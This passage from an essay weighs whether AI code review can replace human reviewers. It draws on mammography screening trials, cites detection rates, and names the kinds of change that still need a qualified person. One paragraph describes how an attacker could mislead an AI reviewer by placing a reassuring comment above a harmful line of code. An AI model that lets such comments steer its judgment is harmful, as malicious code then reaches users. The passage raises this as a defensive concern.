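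MASAI is strong evidence that software can decide where a second expert is needed. Because a radiologist still read every mammogram, the trial didn't test whether software can replace the first expert, as RADAR does for code. ScreenTrustCAD came closer to testing this by having radiologists and AI read the same mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, within the study's margin for being no worse. But ScreenTrustCAD was not a randomised trial of leaving radiologists out.

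Code is also harder to triage than mammograms. Screening looks for one disease, and doctors eventually learn about most of the cancers they missed. Software faults take many forms, and some are never found. Even in screening, better software may help least with the cancers that people miss. In a Norwegian comparison of two versions of the triage software, the newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. AI code reviewers also did better on bugs that people had caught than on those they had missed.

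A software company could copy the MASAI trial's design by randomly assigning changes either to its usual two reviewers or to a system that sends low-risk changes to only one reviewer. The company would learn more if it also planted faults and tracked later incidents.

### Work that still needs a qualified person

Premise 4 is false for a large amount of routine work. Reformatting code, removing unused functions and making the same mechanical edit in a thousand files can go ahead without a reviewer if the tests are good, the source of the change has a clean record and mistakes are easy to reverse. Yang and colleagues are more cautious than Monperrus, but they too accept automatic approval for narrow changes whose failure would do little damage.

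A person still has to decide what the software should do. Tests, proofs and AI reviewers compare code with a statement of its purpose, and they can't detect whether that statement leaves out something important. The person needs to know the organisation and its customers but may not have to read every line. When a feature has a clear specification and thorough tests, people could spend most of their checking on the specification rather than the code.

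Changes that depend on knowledge from outside the code also need someone who has that knowledge. AI reviewers did much worse in the company repositories, where much of the relevant context was missing from the changed lines. Documenting more of that context would help, and respondents to the survey by Newman and colleagues valued such documentation. Until then, an AI reviewer may approve a change that an experienced colleague would recognise as dangerous.

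For changes where a single failure could be catastrophic or irreversible, a detection rate of 55% or even 72% is too low for a final check. A person alone might not do better, since people missed half of the bugs in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. The best available arrangement for these changes is an AI review followed by a qualified person with enough time to look for what the AI missed. The same applies to new kinds of work, which have no clean record yet for a system like RADAR to rely on.

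Code from strangers needs extra care because AI reviewers tend to accept the submitter's account of a change. An attacker could write a reassuring comment above a harmful line, much as an honest comment misled every model in the case described earlier. Somebody also has to set the thresholds for automatic approval, investigate its failures and decide when to switch it off.

Choosing which work people check can save as much of their time as improving the AI reviewer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that audited medical records and sent some of their answers to a clinician. Two agents had almost the same accuracy (72.8% and 72.5%), but to meet the same reliability target, one needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. An agent that more reliably flags answers that may be wrong needs less human review, even if it makes just as many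 mistakes.

Automatic approval also saves less than the average review time per change, because software would approve the easiest changes first. The team from the first example receives 100 changes a day and can read 40, at 15 minutes each. If software could safely approve 60, the team would have just enough time to read the rest at that pace. But if the remaining 40 took 25 minutes each, the team could read only 24 of them a day.
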